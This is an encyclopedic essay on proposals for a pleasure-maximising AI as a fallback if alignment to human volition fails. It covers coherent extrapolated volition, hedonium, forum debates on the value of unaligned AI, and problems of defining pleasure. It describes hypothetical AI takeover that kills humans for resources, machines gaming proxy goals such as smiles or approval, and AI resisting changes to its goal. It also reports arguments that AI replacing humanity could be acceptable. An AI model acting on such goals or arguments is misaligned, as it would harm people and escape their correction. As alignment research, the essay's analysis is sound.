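# Pleasure-maximising AI as a fallback if alignment to human volition fails

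## What is the proposal?

A pleasure-maximising AI would be a machine whose final goal is the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. No such system exists. Philosophers and writers on AI discuss it mainly as a fallback, to be used only if people fail to make a superintelligent AI (one far better than humans at almost every intellectual task) do what humans want. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Many people in that field fear that an unaligned AI, a powerful AI whose goals don't match human wishes, would kill everyone and use the world's resources for something worthless. Their standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. A universe full of pleasure might seem better than that, even though alignment would still have failed.

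### Human volition and why it is a hard target

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes what a person decides from what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. Human volition in this sense includes what people want now and what they would want if they knew more and reflected longer.

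Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea from Fred to everyone. The AI would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we hope to be, and had grown up further in one another's company. It would act only where those wishes agree, and would leave options open elsewhere. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite, replace or switch off. He had looked at proposals to give an AI a short list of moral principles and found that none included a way out if the list was wrong.

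To follow CEV, an AI would first have to extract each person's volition. It would need a full reading of the brain or a decent model of the mind, and a way to infer wishes from it. Those wishes may also be inconsistent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account by Yudkowsky and other editors, last updated in 2023, describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have found such circular preferences in real people. No utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as large as possible) fits them, because onions would need both a higher and a lower number than mushrooms. One can still help the diner, for instance by offering all three toppings at once or by asking what he would say after learning that his preferences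 are circular, but somebody has to choose the method because different methods can give different answers.

Extrapolation has its own problems, and Yudkowsky named three. "Spread" means the improved wish is unpredictable, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means the wish contradicts itself, as when the person would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. "Distance" means the wish is so far from the present person that no explanation could make him understand it.

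The AI must then combine the results across billions of people. CEV is no majority vote: a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. The details of the bargaining rule turn out to matter enormously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a model parliament for settling disagreements between moral theories, with a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation: if talks fail, each member has an equal chance of ruling alone. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to build a hell for everybody else. Count that hell as −100 for its victims, a world under any other dictator as +1, and an empty world as 0. For the other 99%, failed talks are then worth

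0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than nothing, so they would do better to give up the entire future in exchange for a promise that nobody builds the hell. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this flaw and agrees that it rules out the random-dictator starting point. He adds that people who cannot reliably see such flaws, possibly including himself, are not smart enough to implement CEV. Since Yudkowsky invented CEV, this is fairly strong evidence that it is difficult.

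Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes a more general obstacle, which is that utility functions cause problems whenever an agent has to pursue several independent objectives that do not reduce to one another. Ethicists have derived several impossibility theorems from such situations. The Arbital account already treats CEV as unsuitable for a first attempt at a smarter-than-human machine. It recommends starting with a more limited AI that carries out a specific task and trying CEV afterwards.

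Language models have made part of this look easier. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that AI systems will probably understand what people mean, and presents this as a disagreement with what Bostrom wrote in 2014. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do*, grants that current models have a good factual knowledge of human values, but says that developers must still define the right goal, make the machine care about that goal and nothing else, and make it able to carry the goal out. If these judgements are right, more of the remaining difficulty lies in getting a machine to pursue what people want than in describing it, which affects how much a simpler goal would help.

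### Pleasure as the simpler goal

Two positions in moral philosophy stand behind the pleasure goal. Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, so that friendship or knowledge matters only for the feelings it leads to. Some hedonists think that we can observe this directly: *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's summary of her 2016 book, locates the basic moral facts in the intrinsic goodness and badness of experiences such as pleasure and pain. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, whoever has it. Put together, they give an AI one quantity to maximise:

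V = Σᵢ ∫ (pᵢ(t) − qᵢ(t)) dt

Here *i* runs over every being that can feel, now or later, and *p* and *q* are the intensities of its pleasure and pain at time *t*. The formula assumes that all pleasures and pains fit on one scale, which philosophers dispute, as *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* explains. The formula also gives no special weight to existing people, so a new being with a surplus of pleasure adds as much to the total as an equal gain for someone already alive.

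Followed to its end, this arithmetic leads away from human beings altogether. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, starts from the fact that the Sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and that nervous systems use only a part of that. Very efficient computers could run simulated animal nervous systems at a much lower cost in energy. On some accounts of what makes pleasure valuable, designers could go further and strip the software down to just the features that produce pleasure. Shulman gave the name hedonium to computing matter optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium to its counterpart for pain. A hedonistic utilitarian could then estimate the value of a colonised galaxy as

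(amount of hedonium × H) − (amount of dolorium × D),

where H and D stand for the pleasure and the pain that each yields per unit of energy. All human and animal life would be a rounding error in the sum.

Shulman's default guess is that matter designed for pleasure could produce as much pleasure per unit of energy as matter designed for pain could produce pain (H = D). In animals the worst pains may well exceed the best pleasures, because a deadly injury prevents more offspring than a single mating produces, but evolution would not have shaped the designed matter this way. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that severe pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. Shulman replied that the link between pain and damage is a product of evolution that artificial minds need not copy. Nobody has built either kind of matter, so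 both are arguing about what is plausible. If Shulman is right, though, a machine that could fill a galaxy with pleasure could do equal harm if its goal were reversed.

A pleasure-maximising AI is one kind of welfare-maximising AI, since welfare may also mean satisfied preferences or a list of goods. EA Forum's *Hedonium*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits Shulman with the term "hedonium" and contrasts it with "utilitronium". Some people use the two words as synonyms, while others use "utilitronium" for whatever a utilitarian counts as the ultimate bearer of value, such as preference satisfaction. One of the Arbital examples shows how these goals can conflict. A vegetarian might enjoy pepperoni more than any other topping. A simple pleasure maximiser would serve it, provided that it caused no distress later, but a machine that satisfied preferences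 would not. A machine with a list of goods could use one like the philosopher William Frankena's, which includes pleasure, life, consciousness, health and more than two dozen other entries.

Each step towards the wider class brings back some of the complexity that made human volition hard to specify. Yudkowsky pictures human motivation, with some simplification, as a sum of hundreds of components, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, and warns that a machine given only the first ten would sacrifice the rest, for example by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty. A pleasure maximiser would have only one of these components. In *Fake Utility Functions* he compares hoping to compress human morality into a simple utility function to hoping to compress a large computer file to 10 bits. This is a serious objection to pleasure as an ideal, but it has less force against pleasure as a fallback, since its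 proponents already concede that most of what humans care about would be lost.

The proposal is meant for people who would much prefer an AI aligned to human volition but expect not to get one. They are a larger group than convinced hedonists, who may want a pleasure maximiser as a first choice. Some utilitarians would not consider the failure to align AI to human volition a loss. Brian Tomasik criticised the volition proposal from a utilitarian standpoint in *CEV*. In 2013–2014 he was still apprehensive about the conclusions it might reach, though he had grown more sympathetic to its spirit and to compromise between value systems.

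### "Better a Brave New World than a dead one"

Bostrom (2014) argues that because the best solutions, including CEV, may be very difficult to implement, less ideal ones that are easier to implement also deserve attention. His own candidate does not involve pleasure. *Better a Brave New World than a dead one* (Yitz, 2022) gives the plainest statement of a pleasure-based fallback. It was posted on LessWrong on 25 February 2022 and drew nine votes and five comments. Yitz describes himself on the site as an artist and writer who makes video games. The post's title alludes to Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that a drug keeps content.

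Yitz thinks alignment will probably not succeed in time, and wants an emergency plan, the equivalent of a "break glass in case of fire" sign. He rejects violent attempts to stop AI development because they would at most delay it and would make the eventual builders more likely to ignore people with his concerns. To choose among the bad outcomes that remain, he asks the reader to imagine three futures: nothing but excruciating pain forever, nothing but unending pleasure, or nothing at all. He is fairly sure that most people would choose the pleasure. A smaller number would choose nothing, for philosophical or religious reasons, and hardly anyone would choose the pain. Since rough models of runaway AI tend to fall into the same three groups, he concludes that if people are about to create an AI they know to be poorly aligned, and inaction is impossible, they should steer it towards pleasure.

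Yitz cites no survey to support his guess about what most people would choose. The choice he describes is also simpler than any an AI developer would face, because the outcome of each option is certain, and it concerns what people would choose for themselves. In the future he imagines, humans still exist, drugged and happy. By Shulman's arithmetic, a thorough pleasure maximiser would have little reason to keep them, so it isn't obvious that people who would choose lasting pleasure would also choose hedonium.

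The second part of the argument is that this middle ground, between a fully aligned AI and a hostile one, is easier to reach. In the comments, Yitz compares it to fire safety. A sprinkler system that puts out every fire is better than one that only gives people time to leave, but if the better system can't be ready before the fire, the cruder one saves more lives. One commenter doubted that the target was easy to reach, since an advanced AI would keep rewriting its own code and might drift from its original goal. Yitz answered that such an AI would protect its goal, because changing the goal would make achieving it less likely, so only the initial utility function matters. This is a reasonable answer about drift, but it doesn't explain how anyone would install the initial goal. If installing goals is the hard part, a pleasure goal may be scarcely easier to install than one based on human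 volition.

The same commenter would rather humanity go extinct than spend its existence drugged, and suggested aiming for mental stability with occasional peaks of pleasure. Yitz had already added a note to the post, in which he wrote that he does not think anyone should try to build an AI that drugs people into mindless pleasure, and that he meant the post as a parable to make readers think about what a less horrible, partially aligned AI might look like.

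### Three forms of the fallback

The phrase "pleasure-maximising AI as a fallback" can refer to three different plans, and a decisive argument against one may not apply to another.

The most drastic plan is to **launch first**. A group that expects someone else's unaligned AI to arrive soon would build a pleasure maximiser and switch it on before then. The group would need to know how to instil a chosen goal reliably while still not knowing how to specify human volition, and its machine would have to be strong enough to stop or outcompete later systems. The group would also have to be right about what would happen otherwise, because it could not undo the launch. As Yudkowsky notes, a machine that maximises a fixed utility function will resist changes to that function. If researchers solved CEV a year later, they could not use the solution.

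In the backup version of the proposal, the builders aim the AI at human volition but also instruct it to maximise pleasure if that goal proves undefined, for instance because people's extrapolated wishes never converge. The objection that maximising pleasure throws away human values then applies only where the AI could find no such values to follow, provided it judges correctly that the main goal has failed. Under Yudkowsky's own design, a young AI that finds the wishes too chaotic does not guess, but leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. The later Arbital account adds that if no wishes cohere, not even the wish to avoid being turned into paperclips, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition and should rethink it. On that view, a backup goal would make a correctable mistake permanent. The case for a backup goal is strongest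 where shutting down would not keep people safe, because an unaligned AI from another developer would soon follow.

In the nudge version of the proposal, developers who expect their AI to be misaligned, and cannot prevent its creation, try to make it care at least somewhat about welfare. They do not need to write down a complete goal or win a race, and they might settle for an AI that pursues mostly alien ends but gives some weight to the feelings of conscious beings. Yitz's conclusion fits this version best, since he speaks of steering an AI that is coming anyway. The weakness is control, because people who cannot align a system have limited means of predicting how a push towards welfare will affect it. A goal that is partly about pleasure and pain can also go wrong in ways that a goal about paperclips cannot.

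## Why might it be better than an ordinary unaligned AI?

The case for the fallback has four premises:

1. People may fail to align a superintelligent AI to human volition before somebody builds one.
2. An ordinary unaligned AI would probably create little or nothing of value.
3. A world full of pleasure is better than that.
4. Developers can instil a pleasure goal more easily than a goal that tracks human volition.

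If these are all true, a pleasure-maximising AI would be a better outcome than an ordinary unaligned one, and people who expect alignment to human volition to fail should aim for it.

Few people in this debate dispute that alignment may fail. The argument needs only a serious possibility, and the difficulties with CEV supply one.

Progress in language models has weakened the claim that pleasure is the easier target. When Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, no machine could represent human wishes well, so a goal with a one-line formula had a clear advantage. If a trained model already has usable concepts of both pleasure and human wishes, the shorter formula saves developers less work. The fallback also helps only developers who are skilled enough to instil pleasure but not human volition, and nobody knows how wide that range is. For example, if instilling human volition had a difficulty of 10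 and instilling pleasure a difficulty of 8, developers with a skill of 9 would benefit, but those with a skill of 5 would fail at both and those with a skill of 11 wouldn't need the fallback.

What remains is a comparison between two worlds. Let P be the value of the world that a working pleasure maximiser would make, and U the value of the world that an ordinary unaligned AI would make. Developers who manage to replace one with the other gain

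P − U.

The usual argument assumes that a pleasure-maximising AI would produce a large amount of value, P, and that an ordinary unaligned AI would produce an amount, U, that is about zero, as it would be for a paperclip maximiser. Both numbers depend on how one measures value, and people who agree that P is larger than U can still disagree about whether anyone should build a pleasure-maximising AI.

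### Better than paperclips, but by how much?

In a 2021 online debate, one participant was more afraid of many futures with aligned AI than of a paperclip maximiser. The worry was that people might ask an aligned AI to make them more moral, and partly mean that they wanted fewer doubts about what they already believed. Another participant replied that a cooperative bargain among all of humanity could give each person at least something like a private utopia. The first agreed that this would be better than paperclips, but said that a utilitarian would be almost as disappointed by it as by paperclips.

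The reason involves two ways of measuring the distance between outcomes: a linear scale, on which every extra unit of value counts the same, and a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase counts the same. The sceptic roughly guessed that, on the logarithmic scale, the world of private utopias lies about midway between paperclips and a true utopia, which might be a universe full of utilitronium.

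A small example shows how little that can amount to. Give the paperclip world a value of 1 (zero has no logarithm) and utopia a value of a trillion, or 10¹². Their logarithms are 0 and 12. The midpoint is 6, which corresponds to a value of 10⁶, or one million. On the linear scale, the midpoint world has therefore covered only

(10⁶ − 1) / (10¹² − 1) ≈ 0.000001

of the distance from paperclips to utopia, which is one millionth.

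The choice of scale changes what a person should be willing to risk. Suppose someone can choose between the midpoint world for certain and a gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of utopia and paperclips otherwise. On the linear scale, the gamble is worth about 10¹² / 10⁵ = 10⁷, ten times as much as the certain outcome. On the logarithmic scale, the certain outcome is worth 6 and the gamble 12 / 100,000 = 0.00012. A strict total utilitarian uses the linear scale and so would take the gamble, which most other people would think mad.

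The bargainer, one of those other people, wrote that a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill them and everyone they loved, because it could use the atoms in human bodies for minds with more pleasure. They would still choose it over a paperclip maximiser if those were the only two options. But if there were a half-decent chance of something better, they would actively oppose any project to build a utilitarian superintelligence, and they called such a project "essentially enemy combatants". The sceptic answered that they weren't advocating such a project and would be quite scared of one themselves.

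The bargainer considered two repairs. The machine could give weight only to people who already exist, which would bring it close to the bargain they had originally wanted. Or it could count each death as a very large loss, though such a penalty would be hard to add without creating other problems. They also asked whether the blissful new minds might be sad about the killing, which would give the machine a reason to avoid it, but thought this too weak to change the outcome. They saw all of these as patches on a deeper mismatch, which is that neither they nor the vast majority of people are utilitarians. Their own utopia would be full of interesting events, some of them bad, but would rule out true death, the permanent crippling of a mind and eternal torture.

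The sceptic wasn't a committed utilitarian either, but thought there was a significant chance that something close to utilitarianism is correct. They wanted to avoid a future that would hugely disappoint them if they later came to accept it. The bargainer replied that if most people turned out to be utilitarians, the bargain would produce a universe that utilitarians would like. The sceptic asked what would happen if only a minority were, and proposed instead an AI that helps people reflect on philosophical questions.

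Another participant thought that even selfish people should want utilitronium. They argued that this follows if well-being is objective and measurable, and if a person continues in other minds as much as in their own future self. They thought people who could consult a trustworthy AI might move towards utilitronium gradually and by choice. But few people hold that view of personal identity, and a pleasure maximiser would not wait for them to adopt it.

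A handful of commenters can't tell us what humanity wants, but the bargainer's position is coherent and probably common. It is a problem for the fallback because someone can accept that pleasure beats paperclips and still fight a project to build a pleasure maximiser, as long as they see a fair chance of something better. A group that planned to launch first would have to persuade such people that no chance was left, or keep its plans secret from them. The bargainer's test for a shared plan was that nearly everyone should find it much better than paperclips and not worth a race or a war to improve on. A pleasure maximiser is unlikely to pass that test, because it would probably kill the people who have to find it acceptable.

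### Would an unaligned AI really create nothing of value?

The paperclip maximiser has a U of zero because its inventors designed the example that way, but real unaligned AIs might be different. In a 2018 post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an unaligned AI could be morally valuable by its own standards and even by ours. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay from the 2023 AI Safety Camp written partly with language models, analyses his post.

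Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. This includes an AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them, but excludes one with admirable projects of its own. His example of a possible good successor is a simulated civilisation whose members eventually learn about the outside world and work out how to run things there. They would never have tried to do what we want, yet someone might prefer handing them the universe to accepting a 10% risk of extinction. One reader objected that anyone with this preference must expect the simulated people to have values rather like ours, in which case they are aligned in every way that matters. The dispute is partly about a word, but it shows that "unaligned" covers a wide range of minds, so we can't settle their value by definition.

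Christiano thought people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because they could still hand over control later, whereas giving it to an unaligned AI would be irreversible. He also questioned the feeling, which many people have, that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as we are for our children. He thought it just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange analogue of profit.

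*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more favourable to unaligned AI. It argues that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would end civilisation and its future, whereas an AI takeover would replace one civilisation with another, which might go on to settle other galaxies and create vast amounts of moral value. The essay compares this to ordinary generational change, in which everyone who runs the world dies and others take over. It agrees that an AI killing everyone would be a disaster for the people who died, but argues that a total utilitarian, who gives no special weight to our species, can't assume that the value of the future would be lost.

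Defenders of this view give three reasons to expect an AI civilisation to contain something good. First, an AI with an odd goal could still enjoy reaching it. Conscious paperclip makers might take satisfaction in paperclips, much as a person does in a luxury watch, and for a utilitarian the satisfaction counts whatever its object. Second, consciousness may arise easily. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm, and most theories of consciousness refer to kinds of information processing that a computer could carry out. Third, AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up human concepts of what is valuable, even if their preferences don't exactly match human ones.

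Humans are not very utilitarian. Most want to keep natural habitats wild, and few want to create as many happy beings as possible. An AI without these preferences might build datacentres on protected land and fill them with enormous numbers of happy minds. On this reasoning, a total utilitarian can't be confident that an aligned AI would produce a better future than an unaligned one.

Readers of *The standard case for delaying AI* objected that it gave no evidence for a strong claim, and that AIs will probably not care about the things we care about. The essay's reply was that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could be worth far more than a human one or far less. People also disagree about "our" values, and the reply suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sounded impartial.

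Another critic used a toy model to argue that the uncertainty isn't symmetrical. Imagine a million sets of values that fit humanity's general moral concepts, one of which is utilitarianism. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism, and an aligned AI gives each an equal weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number S of the million, drawn at random and equally weighted. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and its weight if it is there is 1/S. Its expected weight is therefore

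(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000.

S cancels out, so the result is the same whether the AI has few values or many. For a utilitarian, the aligned AI is a thousand times better. In general, if one's own values already have some influence, drawing again at random will probably reduce it.

The model assumes that utilitarianism is one arbitrary value system among many. A defender of unaligned AI replied that "create lots of good experiences" is a simple idea that many kinds of mind might arrive at, just as many civilisations might come up with the pyramid. The critic thought that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain themselves and have empathy, and that AIs may lack both. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make that possible. In the usual training of a neural network, a separate procedure adjusts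 the network after each attempt, and the network never receives its score as an input, so it may not need anything like pain. The critic gave about a 20% chance to an explanation of this kind and called the number very made up. Nobody can give a much better estimate at present, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything.

### How much the fallback would gain

The more value an ordinary unaligned AI might create, the less the fallback has to offer. Suppose a pleasure-maximising AI would produce a world worth 100. If an ordinary unaligned AI would produce a world worth zero, a successful switch to pleasure gains 100. If that world would be worth 50, the switch gains 50, and at 90 it gains only 10, which might not be worth the dangers of trying. The world could also have negative value, because AIs that work all day might feel stress or fear, as animals do. In that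 case, the switch would gain more than 100.

The likely size of U depends on whether the AIs create happiness deliberately or as a by-product. One critic of the optimistic view of unaligned AI argued that happiness produced as a by-product hardly matters. A computer used to create the best possible experiences may yield vastly more value per unit of computation than one that happens to have feelings while it designs chips. The critic also suggested that even two agents who both tried to maximise good experiences could differ by a factor of 100 or more in what they achieved, because they might disagree about which experiences are best. A defender of unaligned AI replied that selfish AIs could give themselves intense pleasure, and that this pleasure counts as much as any that an altruist creates. The critic answered that selfish agents would have little reason to create many new minds, so the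 total would stay low.

For a hedonistic total utilitarian, a pleasure-maximising AI may be far better than an ordinary unaligned AI, even if unaligned AIs are conscious and content. If the happiness they produce as a by-product is 1% of what the pleasure maximiser would create, the fallback still gains the other 99%. It loses its advantage only if unaligned AIs would devote a large share of their resources to creating pleasure. The toy model also favours the pleasure maximiser, which puts a weight of 1 on utilitarian values, a million times as much as the average unaligned AI.

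A civilisation of conscious machines might have curiosity, art, friendships and projects, and many people who care about more than pleasure would prefer it to hedonium even if it contained far less pleasure. For them U could be higher than P, in which case switching to the pleasure goal would be a loss. The possibility that unaligned AIs have good lives therefore weakens the case for the fallback most among non-hedonists, who are the people it is supposed to be a fallback for.

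### Utilitarians who would want it anyway

The toy model also implies that a convinced utilitarian should prefer a pleasure maximiser to successful alignment if utilitarianism has a weight of 1/1,000 in an aligned AI and 1 in the pleasure maximiser. Some effective altruists accept this sort of conclusion and say that advanced AI should ideally follow total hedonistic utilitarianism.

One version of the argument compares three futures. In the worst, humanity dies out. In a mediocre one, an AI with normal human values settles every reachable galaxy and supports 10 billion happy people per star. In the best, an AI uses every joule of energy to produce good experiences, which is estimated to be at least 10¹⁵ times better than the mediocre future. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, while 10 billion human brains, at about 20 watts each, use 2 × 10¹¹ watts. The ratio is about 2 × 10¹⁵, which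 fits the estimate even without any improvement on the brain's efficiency. On a linear scale, the mediocre future is then barely distinguishable from extinction, and raising the chance of the best future matters far more than avoiding extinction.

Critics found the mediocre future's population of ten billion suspiciously low, since people expect a single planet to support about that many without advanced AI, and a civilisation with a superintelligence would surely do better. Others argued that an AI could compromise between values. A few planets might satisfy most human values, and utilitarians could have much of the rest. A universe split evenly between utilitarian and other purposes would be about half as good by utilitarian standards as one devoted to them entirely, and developers are much more likely to build an AI that compromises than one that is purely utilitarian. The argument's proponent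 accepted this and concluded that what matters is how much influence utilitarian values have in the AI. That leaves much less reason to insist on a pure pleasure maximiser, at least where people can still align an AI to several values at once. Another objection was that the plan amounts to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. If every group pushed for an AI with its own values while relying on others to prevent extinction, extinction would become more likely.

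Tomasik's critique of CEV is the best-known utilitarian attack on human volition as a target, but it does not lead to a pleasure maximiser. He argues that the choice of whose wishes to extrapolate is arbitrary. CEV includes living humans, but it could as easily include animals, the dead, or people who might have been born. Its designers would also have to choose among a vast number of extrapolation methods, and small differences between methods could change the result completely. He also does not want all human wishes included. Some people want to spread life through the universe regardless of the suffering in it, and others believe that sinners should burn forever. He hopes that better information would remove some of these wishes, but he expects others to remain, just as people still disagree about abortion after careful thought.

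Tomasik would instead prefer an extrapolation of his own values, which give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. He suggests that CEV could be harmful if it made a paperclip maximiser less likely, because a world of paperclips might contain far less suffering than one shaped by humanity's extrapolated wishes, though he adds that it might not. By his standards, an ordinary unaligned AI could be preferable to an aligned one, and a machine that gave equal weight to pleasure and pain would be an odd compromise. One of his readers raised a practical objection that also applies to hedonists. If some people's values are left out, everyone has a reason to finish their own AI first, and mistakes made in that race could easily matter more than the differences between most value systems.

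Someone need not be a utilitarian to worry about mediocre futures. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a really good future is fragile and that people could miss it without any obvious catastrophe. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8.

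Whether a pleasure maximiser would be an improvement of this kind depends on what makes a future good. The series discusses the possibility that a future's value is the product of several factors, so that a zero in any of them makes the total zero. If knowledge or freedom is one of the factors, a future of hedonium has no value, however much pleasure it contains. Forethought has also published a case for eventually handing control to reflective AIs that would revise their values in response to careful philosophy, on the grounds that locking in something close to current human values probably misses almost all possible value. A pleasure maximiser with a fixed goal would also lock in a single view of what is valuable. It would achieve most of the possible value if hedonism is true, but nobody could correct its goal if hedonism is false.

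## Can pleasure be written down as a goal?

The goal of a pleasure-maximising AI looks simple because it fits on one line. With vᵢ(t) for the valence of being *i* at time *t*, meaning its pleasure minus its pain, the earlier formula for total pleasure shortens to

W = Σᵢ ∫ vᵢ(t) dt.

Human readers understand *v* because they have felt good and bad. A machine needs a procedure that takes a description of some matter and returns a number, and a powerful machine would look for whatever matter gets a high number with the fewest resources. A definition that works well for ordinary people can therefore fail badly once a superintelligence optimises for it.

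### What the formula leaves open

To calculate the sum, the machine needs a test for which systems can feel. If the test is too strict, the machine will ignore real suffering in animals or computers, and if it is too loose, the machine may fill the galaxy with things that feel nothing. For example, hardly anyone thinks that flipping an electrical switch from a position labelled "pain" to one labelled "pleasure" does any good, but a loose test might count this as pleasure, and the machine could make far more switches than brains from the same resources.

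Writing pleasure down as a goal requires a unit of intensity. *hedonium is ai alignment*, a LessWrong post which argues that even a well-aligned AI should aim for hedonium, defines valence by numbering the moments of your life so that you would predictably prefer to relive the ones with higher numbers. This gives an order but no unit. If you prefer moment B to moment A, we could number them 3 and 2, or 9 and 4. With the first pair, two moments like A are worth more than one like B (4 against 3), but with the second they are worth less (8 against 9). Asking how many minutes of A you would trade for a minute of B would settle the ratio for you, but it wouldn't tell us whether your B is as intense as somebody else's.

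The zero point decides whether a life adds to the total or subtracts from it. This hardly matters while the population is fixed, because moving the zero changes every total by the same amount. But a pleasure maximiser also chooses how many minds to create. Suppose it can make either ten minds with a valence of 3 or four minds with a valence of 6. The totals are 30 and 24, so it makes the ten. If the true zero is two points higher than assumed, the valences are 1 and 4, the totals are 10 and 16, and it should have made the four. If the true zero is four points higher than assumed, the ten minds it made each have a valence of -1, which means they are in pain.

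The machine also needs a rule for counting copies. If a computer runs the same blissful moment a trillion times, that might count as a trillion moments of pleasure or only one. If every run counts, the most efficient plan is to find the best short experience and repeat it everywhere. If identical runs count once, the machine will make tiny changes to each run, perhaps too small for any mind to notice, so that each one counts as new. The rule also has to cover cases such as a computer that carries out every step twice to check for errors.

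### Outward signs of happiness

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines could learn what happiness is from examples. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic values, rewarding them when people were happy and punishing them when people were unhappy.

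Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with these values would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in a June 2006 email that any number of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled Hibbard out because he had published the idea.

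Yudkowsky's longer answer, in *Magical Categories*, is that labelled examples alone can't determine which concept a machine should learn. Suppose the training set contains smiles, marked as positive, and frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked as negative. The concept "smiling human face" fits all these labels, but so does a wider concept that includes molecular smiley faces, because the training set contains none. A black-and-white image measuring 256 by 256 has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into positive and negative is 2 raised to that power. The right concept seems obvious to people because they know what Hibbard wanted the machine to do. If they were sorting artworks instead, they might say that the Mona Lisa, a painted face, is obviously smiling.

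A later defender of Hibbard thought this was unfair, because Hibbard wanted the machine to learn about happiness and used smiles only as evidence of it. An intelligent machine might work out that happy people tend to have loving families, enough food, freedom and worthwhile jobs, and that drug addicts tend to be unhappy. Progress in language models has made this more plausible than it was in 2001.

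But Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even if the machine has a perfect concept of a smiling human face. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so it will seem to work. Once it is powerful, it can fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start copying them. In 2004, Hibbard revised his proposal to have people's expressions of agreement correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

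By 2008 Hibbard wanted his machine to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". He eventually found a flaw himself, conceding in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) that such a machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot.

A galaxy of smiley faces contains no pleasure, so a machine that produces one has a bad definition of pleasure. Humans modified to be easily satisfied may really be satisfied, in which case a hedonist could say that the machine did its job. People who hope only for a pleasant world can accept that result, but they still need a definition that rules out the smiley faces.

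### Brain activity and reward signals

A definition based on what happens in the brain would be harder to fool with pictures. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, start from research that treats pleasure as a "gloss" that the brain adds to sensations. On this account, the taste of sugar becomes pleasant only when small regions called hedonic hotspots, for instance in the ventral pallidum, add activity to it. A pleasure-maximising machine could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel. It could also rebuild their brains so that one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground, got all the gloss.

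Neuroscience does not define pleasure precisely enough to make it a safe goal for an AI, even for a hedonist. Reward in the brain includes at least wanting, liking and learning. Experimenters can partly separate these, so a machine that stimulated the wrong circuit might produce endless craving with no enjoyment. Regions that normally produce pleasure can also produce aversion when an animal is threatened or has eaten its fill. Neuroscientists can name regions that contribute to pleasure, but they don't know which property of a region makes it do so. A definition based on a brain region such as the ventral pallidum also couldn't be used to identify pleasure in computers, which by Shulman's arithmetic could hold nearly all the pleasure in the universe.

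Reward signals are a more general candidate. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number after each action and learns to maximise the total. If pleasure is whatever functions as a reward signal, it can exist in both brains and computers. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a maximiser could then build trillions of tiny minds, each raising its reward to the highest number it could store.

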